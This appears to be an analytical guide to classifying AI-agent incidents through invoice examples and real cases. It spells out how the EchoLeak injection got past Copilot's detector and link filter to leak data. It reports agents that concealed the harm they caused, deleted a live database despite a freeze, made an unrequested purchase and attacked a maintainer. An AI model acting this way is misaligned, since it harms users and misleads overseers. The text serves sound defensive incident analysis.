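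Attacks worded to get past a particular defence generally succeed more often than the fixed attacks used in published tests, so analysts should treat the reported detection rates as upper limits.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if injections are rare. In an invented example, 1 in 10,000 tool replies carries an injection, and a detector catches 99 percent of injections and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies. In a million replies, it would catch 99 of the 100 injections but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless replies. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms would be correct, or about 1 in 100.

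In general, if *r* is the share of replies that carry an injection, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

When *r* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *d*. In the invented example, raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 percent would add one correct alarm per million replies, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would make about half of all alarms correct.

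The real rate of injections depends on what an agent reads. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages, about 1 in 124,000 of the addresses they searched. At that rate, roughly 1 in 1,250 of the alarms from the detector in the example would be correct. But the search would have missed injections in unfamiliar wording, and an attacker targeting a particular firm can send its mailbox as many injections as they like.

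Tests of a few hundred replies cannot show that a detector is accurate enough. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 339 harmless replies, but a detector that wrongly flags nearly 1 percent of harmless replies could do the same by luck. A firm can estimate the false-alarm rate better by running a detector on a large sample of its own past tool replies.

An alarm that is right once in 100 times is still useful, because it narrows a million replies to about 10,000 that include nearly all the injections. An alert justifies saving the session and looking for a second sign, such as an unrequested action or a new destination, but it is too weak to classify an incident by itself.

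### Automated fact and source checking

Wrong content is probably more common than injections, so at the same accuracy, a smaller share of a detector's flags would be false alarms. But automated checkers are less accurate at finding wrong content.

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could find errors that the researchers had inserted into factual texts and agent logs. Half of the test items contained an error, so guessing would score about 50 percent. On factual texts, the best of fourteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 84 percent in Chinese and 85 percent in English. On agent logs, the best scores were 65 percent in Chinese and 72 percent in English. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

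Some errors in the agent logs were like the misread invoice, where an agent calls the right tool and then distorts the result. A checker can find such an error without outside knowledge because the tool's reply is in the log. However, it has to compare each statement with what came before in a long record, which the models did poorly. Web searches helped models check factual texts, especially weaker models, but cannot be used to look up the contents of a private invoice.

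Citation checkers can raise many false alarms even when they have a good outside source to check against. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented or inaccurate references in scientific papers, which some conferences now screen for. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48 percent of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the good ones. If 2 percent of references are bad, which the researchers consider realistic, only about 16 percent of its flags would be right. That was the highest share among the tools that the researchers had not designed alongside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92 percent of the bad references but wrongly flagged 16 percent of the good ones, so a smaller share of its flags would be right.

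Giving the models access to publication databases helped them catch more bad references, but it also increased false alarms, more than tripling them for Sonnet. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although real papers are often missing from individual databases. Kim and colleagues got better results from a two-stage system, in which their rule-based checker handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. The system caught 99 percent of bad references with about 4 percent false alarms. They regard these results as an upper bound, because they developed the checker together with the test. They also recommend that a person review every flag.

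Most of what agents write is harder to check than a citation. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) counts citations among the easiest cases, since each one is a separate item that can be looked up in an index. No comparable index exists for claims in a policy memo or a clinical note. The invoice assistant's totals fall in between, because the firm can compare each one with the order it placed, but only if it keeps orders in a form that software can search.

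### What to keep

A supplier may not report an overpayment for weeks, and a firm may learn of a leak only when the data turns up elsewhere. By then the evidence may be gone unless the firm routinely saved it. Ezell and colleagues list three groups of information that investigators need. The last column of the table applies their list to the two invoice cases.

| Group | What to keep | What it could settle |
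|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System and user prompts, everything the agent read, its written reasoning, its tool calls and answers, the logs of filters and other surrounding code, times and session identifiers | Whether the hostile email arrived before the send call, and what figure the agent received for the supplier's invoice |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system versions, settings such as the random seed, records of changes, a secure way for investigators to run the same version | Whether the misreadings began after an update, and whether the error recurs in a replay |
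| Tool details | Each tool's name, version and abilities, how the agent gained access to it, any errors, its state before and after the incident | Whether the send tool could reach outside addresses, and which invoices left the mailbox |

Some of this information is too sensitive for a widely read report. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports contain redacted logs, the exact versions involved and a basic description of each tool. Developers and the companies that deploy agents should keep the complete logs and release them to investigators on request.

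EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, shows why those logs matter. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The public advisories describe what the attack did, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the records of Microsoft's changes. This evidence would also help investigators judge whether the repair was adequate.

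Storage costs and privacy limit how long anyone can keep complete logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default. The researchers suggest a standard storage period that a company can extend when an investigation begins. They suggest a longer period from the start where harm is more likely or could be more severe, such as when agents help with financial decisions or can make purchases. An assistant that prepares payments would qualify for the longer period, and 30 days could be too short because a supplier who reconciles accounts every quarter might not notice an error until the logs are gone.

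### The agent's own account

An agent's own account of an incident is weak evidence of what happened. Wang, Alam and colleagues (*Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 2026) rebuilt reported incidents as offline simulations, in a project called ROGUE-AI, and ran several current models through them. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57 percent), and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49 (37 percent). An analyst who relied on these messages to find incidents would have missed many of them, including some in which the agent described the task as it was supposed to go.

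 These omissions need not involve any intent to deceive, because an agent that never noticed the damage cannot report it.

The text an agent writes while it works may not reveal a hazard, even when a tool's reply does. Wang and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, a tool's reply had shown the hazard before the harm occurred. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard in its own text, so a search of its reasoning for signs of concern would have raised no alarm.

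Asking a hijacked agent to explain its action poses a further problem, because the text that redirected it is still in its context. He and colleagues warn that a compromised model can invent a justification for a malicious action, so AttriGuard tests the action instead of asking the model about it. Ezell and colleagues still want investigators to have the agent's written reasoning, since it can contain a false assumption or an explicit plan, but caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action.

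An analyst can therefore use an agent's account to decide where to look, but has to confirm it from records that the agent did not write. In the ROGUE-AI simulations, ordinary code checked for harm by inspecting files, database rows, payment ledgers, sent mail and network logs. Similarly, the analyst can check the mail server's list of sent messages for the forwarded invoices, and compare the bank statement with the original invoice for the overpayment.

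## Assigning an incident to a class

Once an analyst has confirmed what happened, the incident needs a class. People often sort AI failures into hallucinations and prompt injections. Those labels suit the misread total and the forwarded invoices, but they leave no clear place for a payment that an agent sends to the wrong account. An analyst can place most incidents more reliably by answering four questions in order:

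1. Did a person or the agent take the last harmful step?
2. Had the user or operator asked for that kind of action?
3. Did ingested data decide the action, or only fill in a value?
4. Who wrote that data, and with what intent?

### Answering the questions

The last harmful step is the one that turned an error into damage. In the overpayment, it was the user's bank transfer. When a person takes that step because the agent's content was wrong, the incident is a corrupted-output error, and the analyst only has to find out where the wrong content came from. The same applies when another program relies on the content, such as a server running faulty code that an agent wrote. When the agent does the damage itself through a tool, the class depends on why it acted.

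A "kind of action" includes its purpose as well as the tool used. A user who asks for a list of invoices has asked the assistant to read email but not to send any. A user who asks it to pay a supplier has asked for a payment, even if the money then goes to the wrong place. Standing instructions also count as requests, such as a firm telling its assistant to forward every invoice to its accountant.

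Ingested data determines an action when it directs the agent to do something it would not otherwise have done. If the agent was going to act anyway and took an amount, address or account number from the data, the data only supplied a value. Sometimes the data does neither. A useful test, which AttriGuard automates, is whether the agent would still have acted if the data had contained the same facts but could not direct the agent.

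This test separates directing an action from only triggering one. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous coding agent that offered a change to a software project. A volunteer maintainer rejected the change because an AI had written it. The agent then researched the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. The agent probably would not have written the post without the rejection, but the rejection, as reported, contained no request for one, and the agent chose that action itself.

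The intent of whoever wrote the text does not determine the incident's class, though it often determines what the analyst does next. In the ROGUE-AI project, Wang and colleagues took 208 simulated sessions in which an agent had done harm, changed one element of the context at the harmful step, and reran that step. In 13 sessions, removing an attacker's text at least halved the rate of harm. In another 21, which involved no attacker, removing a third party's text had the same effect.

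A control-hijacking error does not require an attacker, because an agent can follow instructions in text that nobody wrote as an attack. For example, a supplier's standard email footer might ask readers to forward the invoice to a billing address that now belongs to someone else. If an agent forwards the invoice while preparing a list, that is a control-hijacking error.

### Two more invoice cases

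Suppose the firm now lets its assistant pay invoices as well as list them. A user asks it to pay a supplier's latest invoice, but an attacker has sent a convincing copy with a different account number. The assistant pays the right amount under the right supplier's name, but the money goes to the attacker. This is **value substitution** because the agent took the last harmful step, the user had asked for a payment, and the attacker's data only filled in the account number.

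The next week, two suppliers called Alder Print and Alder Paint send legitimate invoices. The user asks the assistant to pay Alder Print, but it pays Alder Paint. As before, the user asked for a payment and the assistant took the last harmful step. This incident is a **mistaken action** because neither invoice contained an instruction or a false account number, and the assistant picked the wrong one.

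The two payments would look much alike in a log, since each is a payment call the user expected, but with the wrong party's account number. The analyst can distinguish them by finding the document that supplied the number. The agent correctly copied the number from a false invoice in the first case, and from a genuine invoice that it should not have used in the second. If an honest supplier had mistyped its own account number, the payment would still be value substitution even without an attacker, because the harmful value came from untrusted data.

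The class of the misread total also changes if the assistant is allowed to make payments. If it pays the €14,800 itself, the same misreading leads to a mistaken action instead of a corrupted-output error. Wang, Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about their 695 incidents, noting that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much it does before a user is next involved. An analyst should therefore record the misreading as well as the class, or a change in the assistant's permissions could make one persistent fault look like two.

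### Two questions behind one label

The usual split between hallucination and injection mixes two questions: whether an attacker was involved, and whether the harm came through the agent's words or its actions. The invoice cases include an example of each of the four combinations.

| | Someone relied on the agent's words | The agent acted |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker involved** | A hidden line makes the assistant overstate an amount, and the user overpays | The assistant forwards the invoices to a stranger, or pays into a swapped account |
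| **No attacker** | The assistant misreads a total, and the user overpays | The assistant pays the wrong supplier |

Contrasting hallucinations with injections usually means comparing cases like the misread total with cases like the forwarded invoices, which differ in both respects. If a firm found that its injections cost ten times as much as its hallucinations, it could not tell whether the attackers or the agent's freedom to act explained the difference. The contrast also leaves out the overstated amount and the wrongly paid supplier, which an analyst would have to put under whichever label seemed closer.

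### Control flow and data flow

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from what it calls data injection. In data injection, the damage comes from the agent's attempt to do what the user asked, and the attacker's text does not order the agent to do anything. The paper compares this to attacks on conventional software that corrupt only ordinary data.

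Data injection can work in two ways. In an unsafe data flow, untrusted data, such as the swapped account number, ends up in a tool's arguments or in the agent's final answer. In an unsafe control flow, the agent treats untrusted data as directions because the user's request led it to. For instance, a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide. The agent finds a fake guide and runs a script that installs malicious software.

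The fake guide is difficult to classify, but control hijacking is the better class because the user asked for one program and the guide made the agent install another. The case for corrupted output is that the user did ask the agent to run commands from a guide, and the script is technically a value that the agent passes to a command-line tool. However, a command also determines an action. The record should also note how much the user had delegated. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous and unsafe request may seem to be the root of the problem, but they argue that users can't foresee every consequence of what they ask.

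In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang describe the same division in terms of a plan. An attack can either change the plan or leave it intact and alter a value. An analyst can apply this by listing the steps that the user's request implied and comparing them with the log. If the steps match, the analyst can then check the values.

Stored data makes the comparison harder. In one example, a user asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". An instruction in the stored invoice could change Tuesday's plan (a delayed planning attack), or a stored account number could misdirect the payment (a delayed execution attack). An analyst who read only Tuesday's log might see the harmful payment but not the email that caused it, so the analyst has to trace each suspicious value back to the session in which it arrived.

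### A poisoned source that only falsifies a summary

Kim and colleagues also give the example of a user who asks an agent to search for news and email a summary to someone. One article comes from an attacker and contains false information, which the agent repeats in the email. The agent makes the calls the user wanted, in the expected order.

The email could do harm only if a reader believed its false summary, so this is a corrupted-output error, even though an attacker caused it. If the attacker's text had instead supplied a false recipient address for a confidential summary, sending the email would itself have done the damage, and the class would be value substitution. Both cases are unsafe data flows.

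### The Cursor support bot

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, were logged out when they switched between devices. As Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue*, customers who contacted support received an email from "Sam" that called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The technology site eWeek quoted the email's claim that Cursor worked with one device per subscription "as a core security feature". "Sam" was an AI bot, and the policy did not exist. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, and cofounder Michael Truell acknowledged an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot".

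This incident is a corrupted-output error because customers took the last harmful step. The bot did act by sending an email, but the company had set it up to answer customers, and the harm came when customers believed the email and cancelled. Accounts of the incident describe an invented policy and mention no hostile text in anything the bot read.

The logouts need a separate entry. Truell said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. The bot gave a false explanation for the logouts but did not cause them, and combining the two in one entry would attribute both to the bot.

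Other classifications of this incident emphasize different facts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* has a machine-assigned label of false or misleading information, caused unintentionally by the AI. Wang, Zhu and colleagues use the incident as an example of an unclear agent role, because customers took a bot's reply for an official statement by a company representative. These labels are compatible, since the first describes what was wrong with the content and the second helps explain why people relied on it.

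### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is harder to place because the assistant's reply did the work of an action. Copilot could not send email on its own, so an attacker needed another way to get data out. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the findings of Aim Labs, the research team that discovered it:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like an ordinary business request to a human, so Microsoft's injection detector misses it. It asks for confidential project information and adds that the reply should not mention the email.
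2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email together with internal files.
3. Copilot writes an answer that includes an image, and the image's web address contains confidential data. Microsoft's filter removed ordinary links, but it missed a format that places the address separately at the end of the text.
4. The program that displays the answer tries to load the image automatically. It would block an unfamiliar website, so the image's address uses a Microsoft Teams service that the program trusts. That service contacts the attacker's server and passes on the data.

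EchoLeak is a case of control hijacking. The employee did not have to click or believe anything, and might have noticed only a broken image. Under the coding rule in Kumar and colleagues' registry, the automatic fetching of a resource counts as an action by the agent when the system makes the consequential request with no human choice in between, so the agent took the last harmful step. The user had only asked a question, and the attacker's email caused the agent to send data out of the company. Another program did rely on the agent's reply, but that does not make this a corrupted-output error, because the leaked data could be accurate and the harm would still come from where it went.

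A less automatic version of the attack ended in a clickable link instead of an image, so the data would leave only if the employee trusted the misleading link and clicked it. Because a person would take the last harmful step, this would be a corrupted-output error under a strict reading of the questions, even though Copilot had already put the data into the link on the attacker's instructions. Giving two nearly identical attacks unrelated labels would be misleading, so it is best to record the link version as a chain that contains both classes.

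EchoLeak was also a demonstrated attack. Researchers showed that it could work, but Microsoft reported no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. It targeted a real product, and Reddy and Gujral call it a real-world exploit, but Kumar and colleagues code it as demonstrated because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

### Mistaken actions in practice

In some mistaken actions, the agent does something the user never requested. A journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. In another incident, which Wang and colleagues include in ROGUE-AI, a user told an email assistant only to suggest deletions. The assistant lost that instruction when it compacted its context to save space, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

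In other incidents, the agent takes the kind of action requested but on the wrong target, as with the payment to Alder Paint. ROGUE-AI has a "wrong target" category for agents that act on the wrong database, recipient, account, amount or unit. A separate category, "untrusted instruction", covers agents that follow content from a source such as a web page or email. A swapped account number fits the wording of "wrong target" better, since the agent does not follow the number as an instruction. The analyst would then need ROGUE-AI's separate label for the adversary to show that an attacker had planted the number.

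An unrequested mistaken action can look exactly like a hijack in a list of tool calls. The only difference is that no text directed the agent to take the mistaken action, and an analyst can establish that only with a complete record of what the agent read. If the record is incomplete, the analyst should mark whether ingested data decided the action as "unknown" rather than classify the incident as a mistaken action by default.

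The table applies the four questions to the main cases.

| Case | Last harmful step | Kind of action requested? | Role of ingested data | Source of that data | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread total | User | Not needed | Correct, but misread | Honest supplier | Corrupted output |
| False news summary | Reader | Not needed | Supplied the false content | Attacker | Corrupted output |
| Cursor's invented policy | Customers | Not needed | None reported | None reported | Corrupted output |
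| Forwarded invoices | Agent | No | Decided the action | Attacker | Control hijacking |
| EchoLeak, with an image | Agent | No | Decided the action | Researchers acting as attackers | Control hijacking |
| Swapped account number | Agent | Yes | Filled in a value | Attacker | Value substitution |
| Wrong supplier paid | Agent | Yes | Correct, but the agent used the wrong invoice | Honest suppliers | Mistaken action |
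| Unrequested eggs | Agent | No | No instruction reported | None reported | Mistaken action |

### Incidents outside all four classes

Sometimes the agent's content, action and values are all correct, and a tool causes the harm. One of the ROGUE-AI simulations has a mail server that secretly adds a recipient to every message, so an agent that sends the email its user wanted will still leak it. Wang and colleagues note that such a test measures the component more than the model. They put malicious or altered tools in a separate category, and an incident analyst should do the same.

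An attacker may also pose as the user. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe someone who gained access to a trading agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to make it move 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, worth about $106,200. The prompts came through the agent's own controls rather than through data it ingested, so the incident is closer to a break-in. Classifying it as control hijacking would be a mistake, because searching the agent's emails and web pages for hostile text would reveal nothing.

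### How well labellers agree

A classification is of little use if two people who read the same record reach different answers. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

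For ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues had two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, label 252 incidents independently from the same written guide. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88 on the type of adversary, if any, and 0.65 on whether a decision by the agent caused the harm. Those labels correspond roughly to who wrote the data and who took the last harmful step. The models disagreed on at least one label in 134 incidents, which went to a third model. One researcher later read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the final adversary and root-cause labels in all of them.

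A further check shows that raw agreement can mislead. Without seeing the existing labels, the third model, GPT-5.6-luna, relabelled the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm. In 66 cases (92 percent) it matched the existing labels on whether an attacker was present, but kappa was only 0.68. It matched on the root cause in fewer cases, 55 (76 percent), yet kappa was slightly higher at 0.70.

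Because 62 of the 72 incidents had no attacker, two labellers who usually answered "no attacker" would often agree by chance. Working back from the formula gives a chance agreement of about 74 percent for the attacker and only about 21 percent for the root cause, which had many more possible values. The chance-corrected agreement for the attacker is (0.92 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.68 using unrounded figures.

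The same effect may have lowered the figure of 0.65 for the agent's decision. If both models had answered "yes" for 85 percent of incidents, a kappa of 0.65 would mean that they agreed about 91 percent of the time. Even so, judging whether the agent's own choice caused the harm is probably harder than judging whether there was an attacker. News stories about attacks usually mention the attacker, but judging the agent's choice requires details of the session, such as the earlier conversation and tool replies. Wang and colleagues say public reports seldom include these details. Kumar and colleagues faced similar uncertainty and marked the causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records.

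Human labellers can agree well if they have clear definitions. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, two researchers independently labelled 139 incidents and obtained kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 across twelve types of failure. They had first revised the definitions over more than sixteen rounds, so a team that adopts a new scheme without practice should expect lower agreement.

Small samples can also make agreement look more certain than it is. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports about 90 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.89 on the root causes of failures in an AI service, but the test covered only 31 incidents, and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 1.00.

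Labellers can agree perfectly and still lose information an analyst needs. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), two labellers agreed on all 20 incidents, for a kappa of 1.00. Two of the incidents involved hallucinated legal advice or citations, and both labellers classified them by the legal liability that followed, although the mechanism pointed to a different class. Anyone searching the classes for hallucinations would miss those two incidents.

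None of these studies tested the four questions as worded here. The closest evidence for the questions about requested actions and the role of data is the kappa of 0.70 for root causes. A firm can measure its own level of agreement by having two people answer the questions separately for a sample of incidents. Comparing their answers to each question, rather than only their final classes, would also show which questions cause disagreement.

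### Causes, events and impacts

Some risk specialists would object to classing incidents as injection or hallucination. Politano (2026), in *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, argues that both are causes, which a firm should record separately from the event and its impact. The cause is the weakness or trigger that starts the sequence, such as a prompt injection. The event is what the agent wrongly did or failed to do, such as making an unauthorized transaction. The impact is the business consequence, such as a financial loss.

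Under the scheme, an incident may have several causes but only one primary event, so that the firm does not count the same loss twice. The record should include every material impact. In one of Politano's examples, an attacker puts false information into a customer support database, and the agent begins to recommend a competitor's product. The cause is memory poisoning, the event is incorrect customer guidance, and the impacts are customer harm, lost revenue and reputational damage. By the four questions, this is a corrupted-output error caused by an attacker.

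There is a good practical argument for separating causes from events. A bank that loses €10,000 to a hijacked agent and another €10,000 to an agent's own mistake has lost €20,000 in payments that nobody authorized. Its managers need that total, and may want payment limits that work whatever the cause. They would learn little about what they stood to lose from a single label such as "prompt injection". Politano would make engineers and security staff responsible for the causes and business managers responsible for the events.

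Ezell and colleagues also favour recording several causes. If an injected web page makes an agent send private data to a stranger, they would list both the hostile page and the system's failure to clean its input. They warn that the boundary between a flaw in the system and a problem in its context can blur. They say categories should help investigators find corrective action without restricting the search.

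Politano's events depend partly on their causes. If hostile input redirects an agent, the event is "unauthorized execution". If the agent exceeds its limits without outside manipulation, the event is "autonomous policy violation". The analyst therefore has to establish whether an injection occurred before naming the event, although Politano also says that the risk of unauthorized execution is the same whatever triggered it. This overlap between events and causes is hard to avoid when the presence of an attacker changes what an organization needs to know.

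The classes used here are mixed in the same way, but to different degrees. A corrupted-output error is defined only by wrong content and someone's reliance on it, so it can have any cause. Politano's objection therefore applies more to the word "hallucination" than to this class. Control hijacking is defined partly by its cause, because ingested data must have produced the action. Without that condition, the class would also include unrequested mistaken actions such as the purchase of the eggs.

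The two approaches can share one record. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes classifications of why an incident happened from classifications of the harm it did, and says that a database can usefully hold several at once. The paper treats it as an open problem whether any single scheme can put every incident in exactly one category without becoming too coarse to be informative. An analyst can record the causes, the event and the impacts, then add the answers to the four questions and the resulting class. Managers could then total losses by event, and investigators could search by class or cause.

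Each answer should also include a confidence level. Sidhu and colleagues describe an existing scheme that labels each technical cause of a failure as "known" or "potential". For EchoLeak, the attacker's email is a known cause, while any explanation of why the model followed it would be only a potential one.

### Recording chains that contain both classes

Incident records often fit more than one category. Kumar and colleagues assigned OWASP's agent risk categories to 451 records and gave 350 of them more than one. Some of these multiple labels reflect overlapping categories and automatic rules, but the result suggests that a form with room for only one label would lose a lot of information.

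Suppose that on Monday an invoice assistant follows instructions in an email to change a supplier's bank details in the firm's own files. On Friday, a user asks the assistant for a list of unpaid invoices with account numbers and pays €1,480 into the false account on the list. Monday's change is a control-hijacking error because the email determined what the assistant did, while Friday's list is a corrupted-output error because the assistant did what the user asked but returned a false account number.

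| | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | An instruction in an attacker's email | A false entry in the firm's files |
| **Event** | The assistant changes a record without a request from the user | The assistant lists a false account, and the user pays into it |
| **Impact** | A corrupted record, but no money lost | €1,480 lost |
| **Class** | Control hijacking | Corrupted output |

The analyst should keep this as one incident with two links, in the order they occurred, and answer the four questions for each link. If the links were recorded separately, the cause of Friday's would appear to be a simple clerical error in a file the firm trusts, and Monday's would show no financial loss. If the assistant had made Friday's payment itself, that link would be value substitution, because the false account number came from the attacker, even though it was by then in the firm's own files.

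A database may still require one main class for each incident, and existing practice for choosing it varies. ROGUE-AI's labellers choose the cause closest to the agent's decision, the labellers in *Evaluation Blindness* chose by consequence in their ambiguous legal cases, and Kumar and colleagues put the dominant category first and keep the others. With the four questions, the simplest rule is to take the main class from the link where the last harmful step occurred and to mark every other class that appears in the chain. The invoice incident and the version of EchoLeak that needed a click would then both be classed as corrupted-output errors and marked as containing control hijacking, so a search for hijacks would find them.

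A single step can also contain two errors. Suppose a user asks only for a list, but the assistant decides to pay an invoice on which an attacker has planted a false account number. The payment is not value substitution, because the user did not request it, and it is not purely a mistaken action, because the attacker supplied the account number. It is not control hijacking either, because the attacker's text did not direct the assistant to pay. The analyst can record the decision to pay as one link and the false account number as another, and note that neither definition fits the whole step.

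## Testing the classification by replaying the incident

Finding a hostile instruction in an agent's log is not enough to class the incident as control hijacking, because agents read many instructions that they never follow. For ROGUE-AI (November 2026), Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve prompt-injection exploits against commercial products and ran five models on them. The injected text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, yet only 2 of all 180 sessions ended in harm. To find out whether such text caused an action, an analyst has to run the agent again without it.

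### Exposure and cause

How often agents follow injected text depends heavily on the setting, so a general rate can't settle whether an agent was hijacked in a particular incident. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), whose authors include researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI and at Meta, describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. About 3 percent of the attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark, a model acting as judge rated 19.6 percent of attacked sessions as compromised. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robot arms and found that injected instructions succeeded 82 to 91 percent of the time.

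Another limitation of these figures is that they give the chance that an agent does harm after reading hostile text, while the analyst already knows that harm occurred and wants to know whether the text caused it. If the assistant sent the firm's invoices to the exact address in a stranger's email, coincidence is unlikely. But suppose a user asks the assistant to tidy the mailbox, a hostile email tells any assistant reading it to delete old messages, and the assistant deletes some that the user needed. Either the email or the assistant's own poor judgment could explain the loss, and the log would look much the same in both cases.

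Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it by reading a finished transcript. Their example comes from ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents. About 85 percent of the successful attacks arrived in a response from a service rather than in a local file. But about 85 percent of all the test cases delivered their attack that way, so the figure is not evidence that agents trust services too readily.

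A reader of the log can also pick the wrong step. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that an agent usually decides on a harmful action before the step that carries it out. The best automated judges find the decisive step only about 14 percent of the time on one standard test.

### Turning a report into an experiment

Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a claim with five parts, ⟨*T*, *E*, *H*, *a*\*, *h*⟩. An agent with task *T* works in an environment *E* that contains a hazard *H*, takes the action *a*\*, and so causes the harm *h*. The hazard is the part of the environment that supposedly caused the harm. It can be an attacker's text or something ordinary.

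| Part | Forwarded invoices | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Task *T* | List the week's invoices | Fix a bug in a demo application |
| Environment *E* | A mailbox the assistant can read and send from | A code repository during a freeze on changes |
| Hazard *H* | An instruction in a stranger's email | Tests that use the live database |
| Action *a*\* | Send the invoices | Run the tests |
| Harm *h* | A stranger receives the invoices | The live records disappear |

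The researchers then build two offline copies of the environment. One contains the hazard, and the other is a **matched control**, which differs only in lacking it. They run a model *M* several times in each copy and estimate the hazard's effect as the rate of harm with the hazard minus the rate without it:

*τ*ₘ = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

The term "do" means the experimenter adds or removes the hazard, instead of comparing sessions that happened to differ. A positive result means the hazard makes the harm more likely for that model.

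A good control removes the instruction but keeps everything else that could have led the assistant to take the action. In the control for the forwarded invoices, the stranger's email would stay in the mailbox, with neutral text of the same length in place of the instruction. If the analyst deleted the whole email, any change in the assistant's behaviour might come from the missing email rather than the missing instruction.

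The model also has to make its decision again in every run. *Chronicle* (2026) describes another kind of replay, in which software feeds recorded outputs back into a program and can reproduce a whole session without calling the model. Developers can use this to test the code around the model, but it can't show what the model would have chosen without the email, because it only repeats the recorded choice.

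Wang and colleagues set five conditions for a valid rebuild and check each one:

1. An agent can reach the hazard and cause the harm. A script that acts recklessly has to trigger the harm, and so does a model with instructions to act recklessly.
2. No agent can cause the harm without the hazard. The same reckless runs must end safely in the control.
3. The two copies differ only in the hazard. Code compares their files, tools and prompts.
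4. An agent doing the task in the ordinary way meets the hazard, under no more pressure than the report describes. A model from a different vendor than the builder's walks through the task to confirm this.
5. Every element comes from the report or a primary source, and neutral defaults fill the gaps. A build fails if it adds a rule, a prohibition or a hint.

If conditions 1 to 3 are met, the difference in rates is a fair measure of the hazard's effect within the rebuild. Conditions 4 and 5 connect the rebuild to the real incident, so a rebuild that doesn't meet them tests a different claim.

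Incident reports may be wrong, so the researchers compared each one with the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 of their 253 records and found 2 that the sources contradicted. One was a headline claim that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, during a code freeze, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and Lemkin had told the agent eleven times in capital letters to change nothing. He had not realized that the development version of the app shared its database with the live one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent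 "in development deleted data from the production database" (Fortune, 2025).

Wang and colleagues worked from Masad's statement and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*. In their reconstruction, a system prompt declares a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives in a demo application is broken. Preview, test and production share one database, as documented in a repository file. The test setup recreates the executives table in that database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

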